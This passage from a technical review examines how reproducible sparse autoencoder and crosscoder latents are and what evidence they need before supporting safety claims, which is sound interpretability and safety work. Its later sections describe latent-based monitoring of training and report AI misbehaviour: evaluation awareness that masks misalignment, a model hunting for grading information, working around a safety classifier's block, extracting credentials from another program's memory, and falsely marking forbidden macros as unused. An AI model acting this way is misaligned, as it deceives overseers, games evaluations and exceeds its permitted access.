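A joint dictionary is trained on both models in a single run, which rules out mismatches caused by training two dictionaries from different seeds. But whether a latent looks shared or model-specific then depends on the training loss.

### Latents that only looked new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the L1 penalty made many shared concepts look as if chat training had created them, and describes two ways this can happen.

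The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a weak base direction. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the loss is the squared error plus 0.6 times the sum of the two reconstructed strengths. The loss is lowest when the reconstructed strengths are 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the latent counts as chat-only even though the concept is in both models.

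The second is latent decoupling, in which one shared concept becomes two latents. A shared latent with a coefficient of 2 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same coefficient reconstruct the same activations, and their penalty is also 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The loss is the same for both, so it does not favor the correct, shared description. BatchTopK favors the shared version because that version uses one active latent instead of two.

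To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each latent's chat direction explains the activations of each model. For latent $j$, they found the scale $\beta_j$ that minimises

$$\sum_x \left\lVert \beta_j\, f_j(x)\, d_j^{chat} - h(x)\right\rVert^2$$

for the base model and again for the chat model, then divided the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Applying the same method to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error separates decoupling from shrinkage.

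They compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as fine-tuned-only if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, and as false if the ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: fine-tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
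| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

On Gemma's chat model, the two crosscoders captured the change in behaviour equally well. Using either one to convert base activations into chat activations reduced the gap to the chat model's own predictions by 59% over full responses. But one crosscoder's list of chat-only latents was 24 times as long as the other's, so equal performance on a functional test doesn't show that a list of model-specific latents is right.

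A short list may also be incomplete. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$ on Gemma, 2,035 had ratios below 0.6, but only 134 reached the 0.9 cutoff. Many of the remaining latents may represent concepts that chat training strengthened but did not create.

Even a genuine chat-only latent may not represent a new concept. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts. Some of the pairs may represent a single concept that the chat model uses in new situations. They acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish this from a concept learned during chat training.

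### Fewer false differences, more missed ones

BatchTopK reduces false differences partly because it favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues explain that it selects a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over one that lowers it by 1.0 in only one. When they selected the top latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but no more genuine ones.

This preference can hide real changes when fine-tuning is narrow. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a particular behaviour. BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent for the behaviour in five models with k = 200 and in four with k = 400. The paper's own method, which reserves some latents for differences between the models, found a latent for the behaviour in all ten. So if a standard crosscoder finds no difference, that is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed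 nothing important.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also reserve some latents for each model. On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, their method recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one.

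In the same tests, every kind of crosscoder learned model-specific concepts later than shared ones. Stopping training early would therefore make two models look more alike than they are. With separate dictionaries, short training has the opposite effect, because latents that haven't converged look like differences between the models.

Comparing decoder lengths doesn't work for reserved latents, since their direction in the other model is zero by design. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead trained a linear map between the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and used it to translate each latent's direction into the other model. They then steered both models and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. Reserved latents were more likely to get the highest exclusivity score than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. This is better evidence than decoder length,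 though a direction could also fail to transfer because the map is inaccurate for that direction.

Latents that count as shared can also mislead, because similar decoder lengths don't prove that a latent represents the same concept in both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one that routes tokens to specialised subnetworks. Many of its "shared" latents had decoder directions with a cosine near zero between the two models. If the models were trained separately, this doesn't prove that the concepts differ, because the models' coordinates need not line up.

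A joint dictionary also has its own seed and settings, which can change the list of differences between the models. Kissane and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same two Gemma models as Minder and colleagues. They classed 1.6% of its latents as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder. The two crosscoders differed in width and training text, so the seed may explain little of the gap. Training a second crosscoder with the same settings and a new seed would show how many of the chat-only latents reappear.

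## Which methods make dictionaries more reproducible?

Researchers can make dictionaries more reproducible by combining several runs or by changing the training so that runs differ less. The evidence so far is stronger for combining runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more reproducible dictionary of the same width with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy, but they had to train several ordinary dictionaries first. Longer training also raises agreement between runs, though some latents stay unstable.

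### Combining several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues built their dictionary from GPT-2 runs with different seeds:

1. Go through the latents of all the source dictionaries and keep each one whose decoder cosine with every latent already kept is below 0.7.
2. Estimate the reappearance probability of each latent in this pool.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest probabilities.
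4. Train it on the ordinary loss for about 2 million tokens.

A modest number of source runs was enough for stable latents to dominate the new dictionary, which explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. The sparse probing score improved slightly, from 0.656 to 0.673, while spurious correlation removal fell from 0.269 to 0.258 and targeted probe perturbation fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

This method selects latents that reappear across runs, so their high reappearance probability is expected. The dictionary's good reconstruction with so few unstable latents is more informative. But a latent that appears in only one run in ten could represent a rare feature, and this method would discard it early. An analyst looking for rare behaviour may want to keep the whole pool.

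*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) describes two methods that keep every latent. The first, naive bagging, averages the reconstructions of eight SAEs with different initial weights. This is equivalent to one dictionary that contains all their latents, with each coefficient divided by eight. The second, boosting, trains each SAE to reconstruct what the previous ones missed, then adds the reconstructions together. The paper compares both methods with a single SAE that has as many latents as the whole ensemble.

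| Dictionary | Explained variance, Pythia-160M | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B | Agreement, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wide SAE | 0.987 | 0.204 | 0.948 | 0.268 |
| Bagging | 0.929 | 0.731 | 0.974 | 0.633 |
| Boosting | 0.998 | 0.680 | 0.995 | 0.583 |

The agreement measure is lenient. Gadgil and colleagues ran each experiment five times and recorded each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent from the other four runs. Bagging would score higher than a single ordinary SAE even though it changes no latent, because the search covers 32 ordinary dictionaries instead of four. A latent with a 10% chance of a close match in each dictionary would have at least one match 34% of the time among four dictionaries and 97% among 32.

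The comparison with the wide SAE doesn't have this problem, but the wide SAE was a weak baseline. It was about as sparse as the whole ensemble, so it had far more active latents than any one member, and a high k tends to reduce agreement. Its score of 0.204 on Pythia is only slightly above chance, which is about 0.16 to 0.17 for a search through 100,000 to 1 million latents in 768 dimensions.

Bagging also makes interventions harder. If all eight dictionaries contain a latent for the same concept, removing one copy removes only about an eighth of the concept's contribution. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that these copies explain why bagging did worse than the wide SAE at removing spurious correlations in a test that ablates only 20 latents. Boosting did better than the wide SAE on the same test, but its eight SAEs must train one after another.

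### Restricting what a run can learn

The largest reported gain comes from archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, developed for vision models. Each decoder direction has to stay close to a weighted average of real activations. With one direction per row, the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where $C$ contains 32,000 cluster centres of the training activations. Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ allows each direction a small departure from the average. On the vision model DINOv2, the mean matched cosine was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK, and explained variance fell only from 0.895 to 0.893. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text but could not get competitive reconstruction. The gain in agreement also has another explanation, discussed below.

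Another approach gives the latents a fixed order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the nested groups of Matryoshka SAEs so that every initial segment of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \le \ell} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2.$$

Here $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to the first $\ell$ latents. Early latents appear in almost every term, so the most useful features should come first. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the early latents agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but agreement across the whole dictionary was lower and reconstruction was slightly worse. The method may help an analyst who needs only the most prominent latents, but rare features are likely to come late in the order, where agreement is lowest.

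A related method trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 setup, this raised the stable share from 52% to 72% and lowered the unstable share from 10% to 3%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876. They also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. This also reduced instability, but it lowered explained variance much more.

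Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain the encoder instead. They require each encoder row $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ to have a dot product of 1. Training updates a free vector $a_i$, from which they compute the encoder row:

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i.$$

For $d_i = (1, 0)$ and $a_i = (0.4, 0.3)$, this gives $e_i = (1, 0.3)$. With zero biases, an activation of $2d_i$ gives the latent a coefficient of exactly 2. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned dictionaries generally reconstructed better than ordinary ones at the same sparsity. On Gemma, with 65,000 latents and k = 20, aligned dictionaries also agreed more than ordinary ones throughout training.

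Part of that gain could come from aligned training nearly eliminating dead latents, which would raise average agreement even if the live latents agreed no better. The runs were also short (50 million tokens, with each latent in the Gemma dictionary active about 15,000 times on average), so the method may speed up convergence without raising the final level of agreement.

The L2 weight penalty in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive at k = 40. The share of live latents that recur across seeds rose more than tenfold, but the number of recurring latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 590. The researchers suspect that the penalty mostly finds a suitable dictionary size. To test this, they would need to compare the penalised dictionary with an unpenalised one of about 1,700 latents, which they leave to future work.

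*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* makes small changes to the architecture and training of a TopK SAE and reports lower reconstruction error and better stability. It also shows that the resulting dictionaries approximately satisfy the restricted isometry property, so their coefficients are nearly identifiable.

### Better coefficients or different text

Choi and colleagues think that some disagreement comes from the encoder. It computes the coefficients in a single pass, and if they are inaccurate, training adjusts the decoder directions to fit the wrong values. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the coefficients that minimise

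$$\tfrac12\lVert x - W_{dec}\,z - b_{dec}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0.$$

It then recalculates the nonzero coefficients without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and uses the result to update the directions.

Across two vision models and two language models, ConSDL improved agreement in directions by 17.6% and in coefficients by 35.9% over the average of six SAE types. The gains over the best of the six would be smaller. ConSDL also has to run a search for every activation, while an ordinary SAE needs only one pass through its encoder.

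*FaithfulSAE* (Cho et al., 2025) instead trains dictionaries on text that the model generated itself, which made them agree more across seeds. Training on this text could reduce coverage, because a model may rarely produce the unusual behaviour that a safety analyst is looking for unless someone prompts it to.

### Agreement that the method builds in

A training method can easily make dictionaries agree even if they learn nothing about the model. If every run froze its decoder at the same random directions, the mean matched cosine would be exactly 1. Benchmark scores might not reveal this problem, since the partly frozen dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* scored close to fully trained ones.

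*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows that archetypal SAEs have a milder version of this problem. In the original design, every run uses the same cluster centres and $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so all runs begin with identical decoder directions and differ only in their encoder weights and data order. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start to separate the effect of the shared start from that of the archetypal constraint.

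| Dictionary | Initial directions | Agreement, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | random | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.800 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | shared centres | 0.757 | 0.542 | 0.830 | 0.758 |
| TopK | shared centres | 0.932 | 0.570 | 0.888 | 0.914 |

Agreement here is one minus the paper's mean cosine distance. With the shared start, the ordinary SAE had higher agreement across runs than the archetypal SAE and also reconstructed better. High agreement therefore doesn't require the archetypal constraint, which reduced agreement in these tests.

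The two Pythia scores of 0.800 and 0.830 are similar, but only the TopK score is evidence that the data lead different runs to the same latents. The TopK runs started from different random directions and became more similar during training, while the archetypal runs started with identical directions and became less similar. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal runs random starts as well, the runs' mean best cosine reached about 0.65 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.83 for TopK.

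Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosine similarity overstates agreement when the activations have a large mean. On Pythia, pairs of different cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.36, which fell to almost zero after they subtracted the mean. Suppose each direction has 36% of its squared length along the mean and the rest at right angles to it. If the remaining parts of two directions have a cosine of $c$, the full directions have a cosine of $0.36 + 0.64c$. If $c = 0.55$, the result is 0.71, which passes the usual cutoff. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their activations, which would prevent this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code, so it is unclear how much this effect contributed to the reported 0.927.

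These tests used images of rabbits and one layer of Pythia, with a single set of hyperparameters, so the constraint might help in other settings. But they show that the original comparison doesn't establish that the constraint caused the agreement.

Ordered SAEs can give a similarly misleading result. When Wang and colleagues trained them on two different text collections from the same seed, agreement between the full dictionaries was about 0.8. They suspect this is because the later latents hardly moved from their starting directions.

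Runs with independent starts can also agree on the wrong directions. In one of Wang and colleagues' synthetic tests, ordinary dictionaries had a mean matched cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true directions. In Song and colleagues' synthetic data, grouping the true features raised agreement between runs without improving recovery of those features.

Agreement between runs is still informative when their starts are independent. Across the methods and synthetic settings that Choi and colleagues tested, it correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. Those results ranged from near-complete failure to near-perfect recovery, so the correlation is less useful for choosing between two methods that both work fairly well.

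### Tests with known answers

Three of these methods have been tested against answers that don't depend on a second run.

| Method | Test | TopK | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered SAE | mean cosine with 100 known directions | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| ConSDL | mean cosine with 12,288 known directions | 0.18 | near 1 |
| Archetypal SAE | accuracy at detecting objects in collages, DINOv2 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
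| Archetypal SAE | mean best cosine with an image classifier's class directions, ViT | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The ordered SAE's advantage did not carry over to a second synthetic test, based on Song and colleagues' setup. When features were about equally common, ordered, TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries all recovered the true directions with a cosine of about 0.9. In the first test, Wang and colleagues also froze latents one at a time during training. They did not do this on Gemma, so the result in the table is weak evidence about the language-model version.

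ConSDL recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including ones with wide dictionaries and very uneven feature frequencies, but the ordinary SAEs it beat were trained on only 1 million activations, repeated five times. At the largest width, that is about 24,000 activations per latent, as few as in Ghosh and colleagues' shortest run, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. Separately, Choi and colleagues kept each trained TopK dictionary fixed and searched for better coefficients. With 3,072 latents, where the directions were already accurate, the correlation with the true coefficients rose from 0.86 to 0.95. At the largest width, where the directions were poor, it stayed at 0.02, so searching for better coefficients after training can't make up for a badly learned dictionary.

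The two archetypal results don't compare runs, so a shared starting point can't inflate them in the same way. Archetypal SAEs may therefore find more meaningful directions in vision models even if they don't make independent runs converge. But Fel and colleagues did not test an ordinary SAE started from the same cluster centres, so the starting point could again explain some of the gain.

Tests of behaviour are less complete. Aligned training improved spurious correlation removal on Pythia at every sparsity level, but on Gemma it did slightly worse than standard training when few latents were active. The weight penalty improved steering, but only for latents with valid labels. A stricter test would repeat Li's comparison of matched ablations, which used ordinary vision dictionaries, on dictionaries trained with these methods. This would show whether a method makes interventions reproducible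 as well as directions.

### Predicting stability from one run

Lim and colleagues offer a cheaper alternative for analysts who can't train several dictionaries. Their classifier predicts which latents are stable from six statistics of a single TopK run:

- how often the latent activates
- its mean coefficient when active
- its mean cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it
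- the length of its encoder row
- its encoder bias

They fitted a logistic regression to latents whose stability they knew from three seeds. The 87% ranking accuracy mentioned earlier is an AUROC of 0.87 for Pythia-70M at k = 64. The AUROC fell to 0.71 at k = 256, where few latents were stable.

The classifier also works on models it was not fitted to, so it could save an analyst from training more seeds. It scored 0.85 on Pythia-160M and 0.82 on Pythia-410M, each within about 0.01 of a classifier fitted to that model. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the six statistics using GPT-2's own averages and spreads. With Pythia's scaling it scored 0.41, worse than chance, because the reconstruction statistic varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 and dominated the prediction.

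The classifier transfers much less well from dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens to those trained on 1 billion. Rescaling the statistics for this transfer lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.63. An analyst should therefore use a classifier fitted to dictionaries with a training budget and k similar to their own.

Even under good conditions, the classifier's prediction for a single latent is uncertain. If the scores of stable and unstable latents follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.87 allows a cutoff that accepts 79% of stable latents and 21% of unstable ones. When 76% of latents are stable, about 92% of those accepted would be stable. This estimate excludes latents that matched in only one of the other two runs and those with fewer than 100 activations in the test text. The classifier can therefore help an analyst choose which common latents to examine, but for a rare latent,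 the analyst would still need a second run and enough examples to compare the matches.

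## What should be shown before a feature supports a safety claim?

AI developers already use latents as evidence about safety, mainly in system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. How much support a latent needs depends on the claim. If reviewers use a latent only to choose which transcripts to read, an error does little harm, but a latent offered as proof that a model has no hidden motive needs far more evidence.

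### How developers have used latents

In 2025, Anthropic studied whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised safety tests as tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that latents related to evaluations became active more often during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model along these latents. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects in honeypot scenarios, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and in longer audits. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8% when the researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector.

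That result is evidence that the model's clean score depended on something along the subtracted direction, whether or not another dictionary contains that direction. The subtraction could also have disturbed something unrelated to tests, so the result doesn't show that the rate in real use would be 8%.

That year, OpenAI researchers used a feature dictionary to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaves in unrelated areas. They compared latent activations before and after fine-tuning and found a latent for a toxic persona. Steering with this latent could produce or reduce the misbehaviour, and its activity helped distinguish misaligned models from normal ones.

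Anthropic used latents on a larger scale for Claude Mythos Preview. In the April 2026 system card, Anthropic describes how it monitored training:

1. An automated pipeline used contrasting pairs of texts to pick latents for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).
2. Researchers added latents that had stood out when they investigated individual transcripts.
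3. They regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which a latent's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the latent was active for a dull reason, such as a character's lines in a story.
5. People read the most concerning transcripts.

In one flagged transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information on how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. The commands are in the transcript, so this finding doesn't depend on the latent. But the choice of dictionary affects which transcripts are flagged and which are never read.

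Anthropic trained the SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from post-training. Its description of the method doesn't include the SAE's width, its training budget or a comparison between seeds. Anthropic also ran its analyses on several early versions of the model and found that the causal effects of individual latents often changed during post-training. A steering result from an early version may therefore not hold for the released model, even if the dictionary stays the same.

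Anthropic's later system cards rely mainly on tools other than SAEs for this work. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic trained probes, classifiers that read one chosen property from the activations, and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. It then examined the transcripts they flagged with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also describes an investigation that used an NLA. One reason for the change is that trained researchers still have to interpret what SAEs produce, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

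Reproducibility is also a problem for other tools. An NLA is a trained network, so a second training run could describe the same activation differently. Anthropic warns that NLAs can hallucinate, and that a description alone shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is acting on that concept. A linear probe depends less on the random seed. If researchers fit one by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, it has a single best solution, although that solution depends on the labelled examples they chose.

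Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it would give SAE research lower priority, after linear probes did better than SAE latents at detecting harmful intent in prompts. It still released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later that year. If a team already knows what it wants to detect, a probe is the obvious alternative to a latent. The case for a dictionary is stronger when nobody has thought to label the concept yet.

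### Proposed reporting standards

Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report agreement between runs, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They recommend that anyone who designs, benchmarks or shares SAEs report PW-MCC, averaged over pairs of runs. They ask less of one-off applied work on a fixed architecture, where longer training or a wider search of settings may be a better use of compute. Researchers who don't compare runs in such work should treat that as a limitation.

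Most uses of latents in system cards seem to be one-off applied work, so the lighter version of the proposal covers the cases where a mistake could matter most. Even the full version would provide little evidence about a named latent. For example, a reader could not infer from a PW-MCC of 0.80 for the Mythos Preview dictionary whether the "strategic manipulation" latent would appear in a second dictionary.

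Ghosh and colleagues' recommendations depend on the purpose of the study. They advise against defaulting to the largest available set of activations when a study needs only functional scores, and ask for an explicit reproducibility check when it treats individual latents as scientific objects. This fits safety work better, because the check applies when a claim names a particular latent. But they don't say how many runs the check needs or what result would pass.

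*Null-Calibrated Evaluation* makes the broadest proposal, which combines four results: reconstruction, decoder matching compared with chance, agreement in activations on held-out text, and a test against known answers or a downstream task. Each of these can fail while the others look good. Two dictionaries can pass the first three and still divide the activations in a way the model doesn't, which only the fourth could reveal.

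A developer who followed this list would have to train at least one more dictionary and publish more than most system cards have room for. The published evidence would describe the dictionary as a whole, so the developer would still need a separate argument for each latent it names.

### Does a tested latent have to recur?

A researcher who has shown that a latent predicts or changes behaviour could reasonably question the need for a second dictionary. If subtracting a direction stops a model from searching for passwords, that result holds even if no other training run finds the direction. Recurrence across dictionaries also can't replace such tests. Song and colleagues warn that highly consistent dictionaries can still produce explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to the model.

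The objection holds for claims about the direction itself, but written claims usually go further because they take their wording from the latent's label. In one Mythos Preview session, the model tried to add a risky permissions flag to a script, and a safety classifier blocked it. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave the flag out and add a comment telling the user to supply it at launch. Latents for policy violation, evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote this.

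A tool that describes activations in words indicated that the model represented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Without the tool's evidence, it would be easy to report that the model knew it was doing wrong.

A second dictionary might have had separate latents for working around obstacles and breaking rules, with only the first active. The report would then have described the same activations differently. Intervening on the original latent cannot rule this out, because the intervention tests the direction rather than the boundaries of the concept. A tested latent therefore needs to recur in other dictionaries only if the claim treats its label as one of the model's own categories, not if the claim is about what its direction predicts or does.

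### Detecting a behaviour

A claim that a latent detects deception needs a test on examples that weren't used to choose the latent. Suppose an analyst has eight deceptive transcripts and eight honest ones, and a dictionary of 65,536 latents that are each active on a random half of all transcripts. The chance that a given latent is active on all the deceptive transcripts and none of the honest ones is $2^{-16}$, or one in 65,536. So the analyst should expect to find one latent that separates the two sets perfectly, even though no latent has anything to do with deception. On eight new transcripts of each kind, that latent would be right about half the time.

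The forum post *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* shows both the value and the limits of retesting. It applied a public SAE to a model that Anthropic trained to be deceptive, and compared responses that concealed something with responses that confessed it. Forty-three latents still separated the two groups after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test for each latent stricter as the number of tests grows.

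The signal reappeared in independent releases of the dataset when the analysis used activations from the assistant's responses alone, but not when it used activations from whole conversations. A comparison with the base model also suggested that some of the latents reflected ordinary wording patterns that the deceptive training had amplified. A monitor built on those latents might flag an honest answer because of its evasive phrasing, so a fair test has to include honest text that sounds evasive.

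False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. If one transcript in 1,000 contains the behaviour, and a latent flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, only about 8% of flagged transcripts will contain it. Using more latents adds false alarms, so with 20 independent latents, each flagging 1% of transcripts without the behaviour, 18% of those transcripts would get at least one flag. Anthropic's filtering and manual review are therefore essential to its method, and reports should give the performance of the whole procedure.

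It also helps to run the detector where the behaviour should be rare. Anthropic found signs of spoken or unspoken evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns in its automated audits of Mythos Preview, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) from ordinary internal coding sessions. That check used verbal descriptions of activations instead of latents, but a latent needs the same kind of comparison. Anthropic cautions that false positives could be more common in real sessions with higher stakes.

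The developer can do all of this with one dictionary, as long as it keeps that dictionary and names it. If the developer retrains the dictionary or the model changes, the developer has to repeat the test, because the best-matching latent may activate on different text.

### Changing a behaviour

Causal claims need an intervention, but interventions can easily mislead, as Mythos Preview shows. In one session, a user asked the model to push a signed code change, but the model had no credentials to sign it. After some searching, it tried to extract the credentials from the memory of another running program. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" was most active when the model suggested using tools that read a program's memory.

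Anthropic replayed the session while steering along this latent in both directions. Subtracting the latent reduced the credential hunting, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the credential hunting, but this time because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. An analyst who had tried only one direction would have concluded that the latent promotes credential hunting (from subtraction) or prevents it (from addition).

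In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour but stronger steering suppressed it. Anthropic suggests that such latents carry both the idea of the action and a negative connotation, which causes refusal when the connotation is strong enough. It supports this by reporting that the ten emotion vectors closest to the latent were all negative and high in arousal. But the closest had a cosine of 0.13 with the latent, which accounts for less than 2% of the latent's squared length, so the refusals are better evidence for this explanation than the similarity to emotion vectors.

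A convincing steering test therefore both amplifies and inhibits the feature, at several strengths. It also needs control vectors, because pushing activations in any direction can change what a model does. In separate experiments on evaluation awareness, Anthropic built its controls from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Inhibiting the evaluation vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, and readers could compare this increase with the controls to judge how much of it came from steering in general.

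How researchers choose what to test also matters. When Anthropic looked for causes of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, it steered with many candidates, including latents chosen because their interpretations seemed relevant. The three groups with reliable effects consisted of emotion and persona vectors, so a relevant label was not enough to predict an effect. If researchers tested 100 ineffective candidates at a 5% significance level, about five would appear to work by chance, and they could identify these false positives only by repeating the test on new transcripts.

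Sometimes it is right to make no causal claim. In two training transcripts, latents and verbal descriptions of activations pointed to unspoken reasoning about a grader. In one transcript, the model had used macros against instructions and then defined an unused variable indicating that it had used none. Anthropic says it did not test whether the unspoken reasoning affected the output in either case, so the evidence supports only a claim about what was active.

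Steering evidence applies to the direction that the researchers tested. They need a further test to extend it to a matched latent in another dictionary, because ablation results often do not transfer between matched latents.

### Naming a unit of the model

The claim that a model represents something as a distinct unit, and that a given latent is that unit, does need recurrence. How many runs this takes is a matter of simple probability. If a latent reappears in an independent run with probability $p$, it reappears in all of $n$ runs with probability $p^n$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

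$$p_{low}^{\,n} = 0.05, \qquad p_{low} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Other runs, all containing a match | 95% lower bound on reappearance probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Three matches out of three are compatible with a latent that most runs would miss. The run in which the analyst found the latent doesn't count towards $n$, because it contains the latent by definition. Reaching a lower bound of 0.95 therefore takes 60 dictionaries in all, the original and 59 matches. With ten other runs, a single miss lowers the bound from 0.74 to 0.61. An analyst who allows for one miss needs 93 other runs to reach 0.95.

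Estimating a dictionary's average agreement takes far fewer runs than estimating the agreement of a single latent, because the average pools thousands of latents. If matched cosines have a standard deviation of 0.2 and latents vary independently, the average over 16,384 of them has a standard error of about 0.002. Latents aren't fully independent, since a bad run can affect all of them at once, which is a good reason to train a third dictionary. Two or three runs are usually enough to estimate the average, but they provide little information about any one latent.

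These bounds use only the record of the latent in question. An analyst can get a better estimate by also using data from similar dictionaries. Given the shares of stable, unstable and intermediate latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment, a randomly chosen latent that matches in three other runs has a 69% to 86% chance of being stable, depending on how the intermediate group is spread out. This method is least reliable for safety work, where the latent may be rare, the dictionary much wider and the model very different from GPT-2.

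The first extra run is also more useful than it appears from the table, because it can rule out unstable latents, which by the usual definition have at most a 5% chance of a match. A developer with the budget for only one more dictionary could check every latent it plans to name and drop the claims about those that have no match.

The formula holds only if the runs are independent, so they need different initial weights and preferably different text. Rerunning the same code with the same seed adds nothing to $n$. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* points out that byte-for-byte reproduction is guaranteed only within a single computing environment, and even an exact copy would not show whether the result depends on the seed.

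Claims about circuits need more evidence, because several latents have to reappear together. If a circuit has 20 latents that each reappear independently with probability 0.95, only 36% of runs will contain all of them. An analyst should count the runs that reproduce the whole circuit instead of checking its latents one by one. Matching decoder directions is not enough either, since a matched latent can activate on different inputs or have a different effect.

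Training sixty dictionaries is feasible for a small model, where researchers have trained 96, but probably not for a frontier model. A developer can instead make a narrower claim about the tested direction, or compare the space that a group of related latents spans. Training methods that make dictionaries more reproducible could reduce the number of failures, as long as the dictionaries don't agree just because they started from the same initialization, but these methods don't reduce the number of clean runs that a given bound requires.

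### Claiming that a feature is absent

Some of the early enthusiasm for dictionaries came from researchers, cited by Paulo and Belrose, who hoped to list every feature in a model and so verify safety properties such as that it "will never lie". That would require a complete list, and Paulo and Belrose's results show that a dictionary is far from complete. The ninth of their Pythia runs still added roughly 11,500 latents that the other eight lacked. Many of these may be of no interest, but some had clear and accurate labels.

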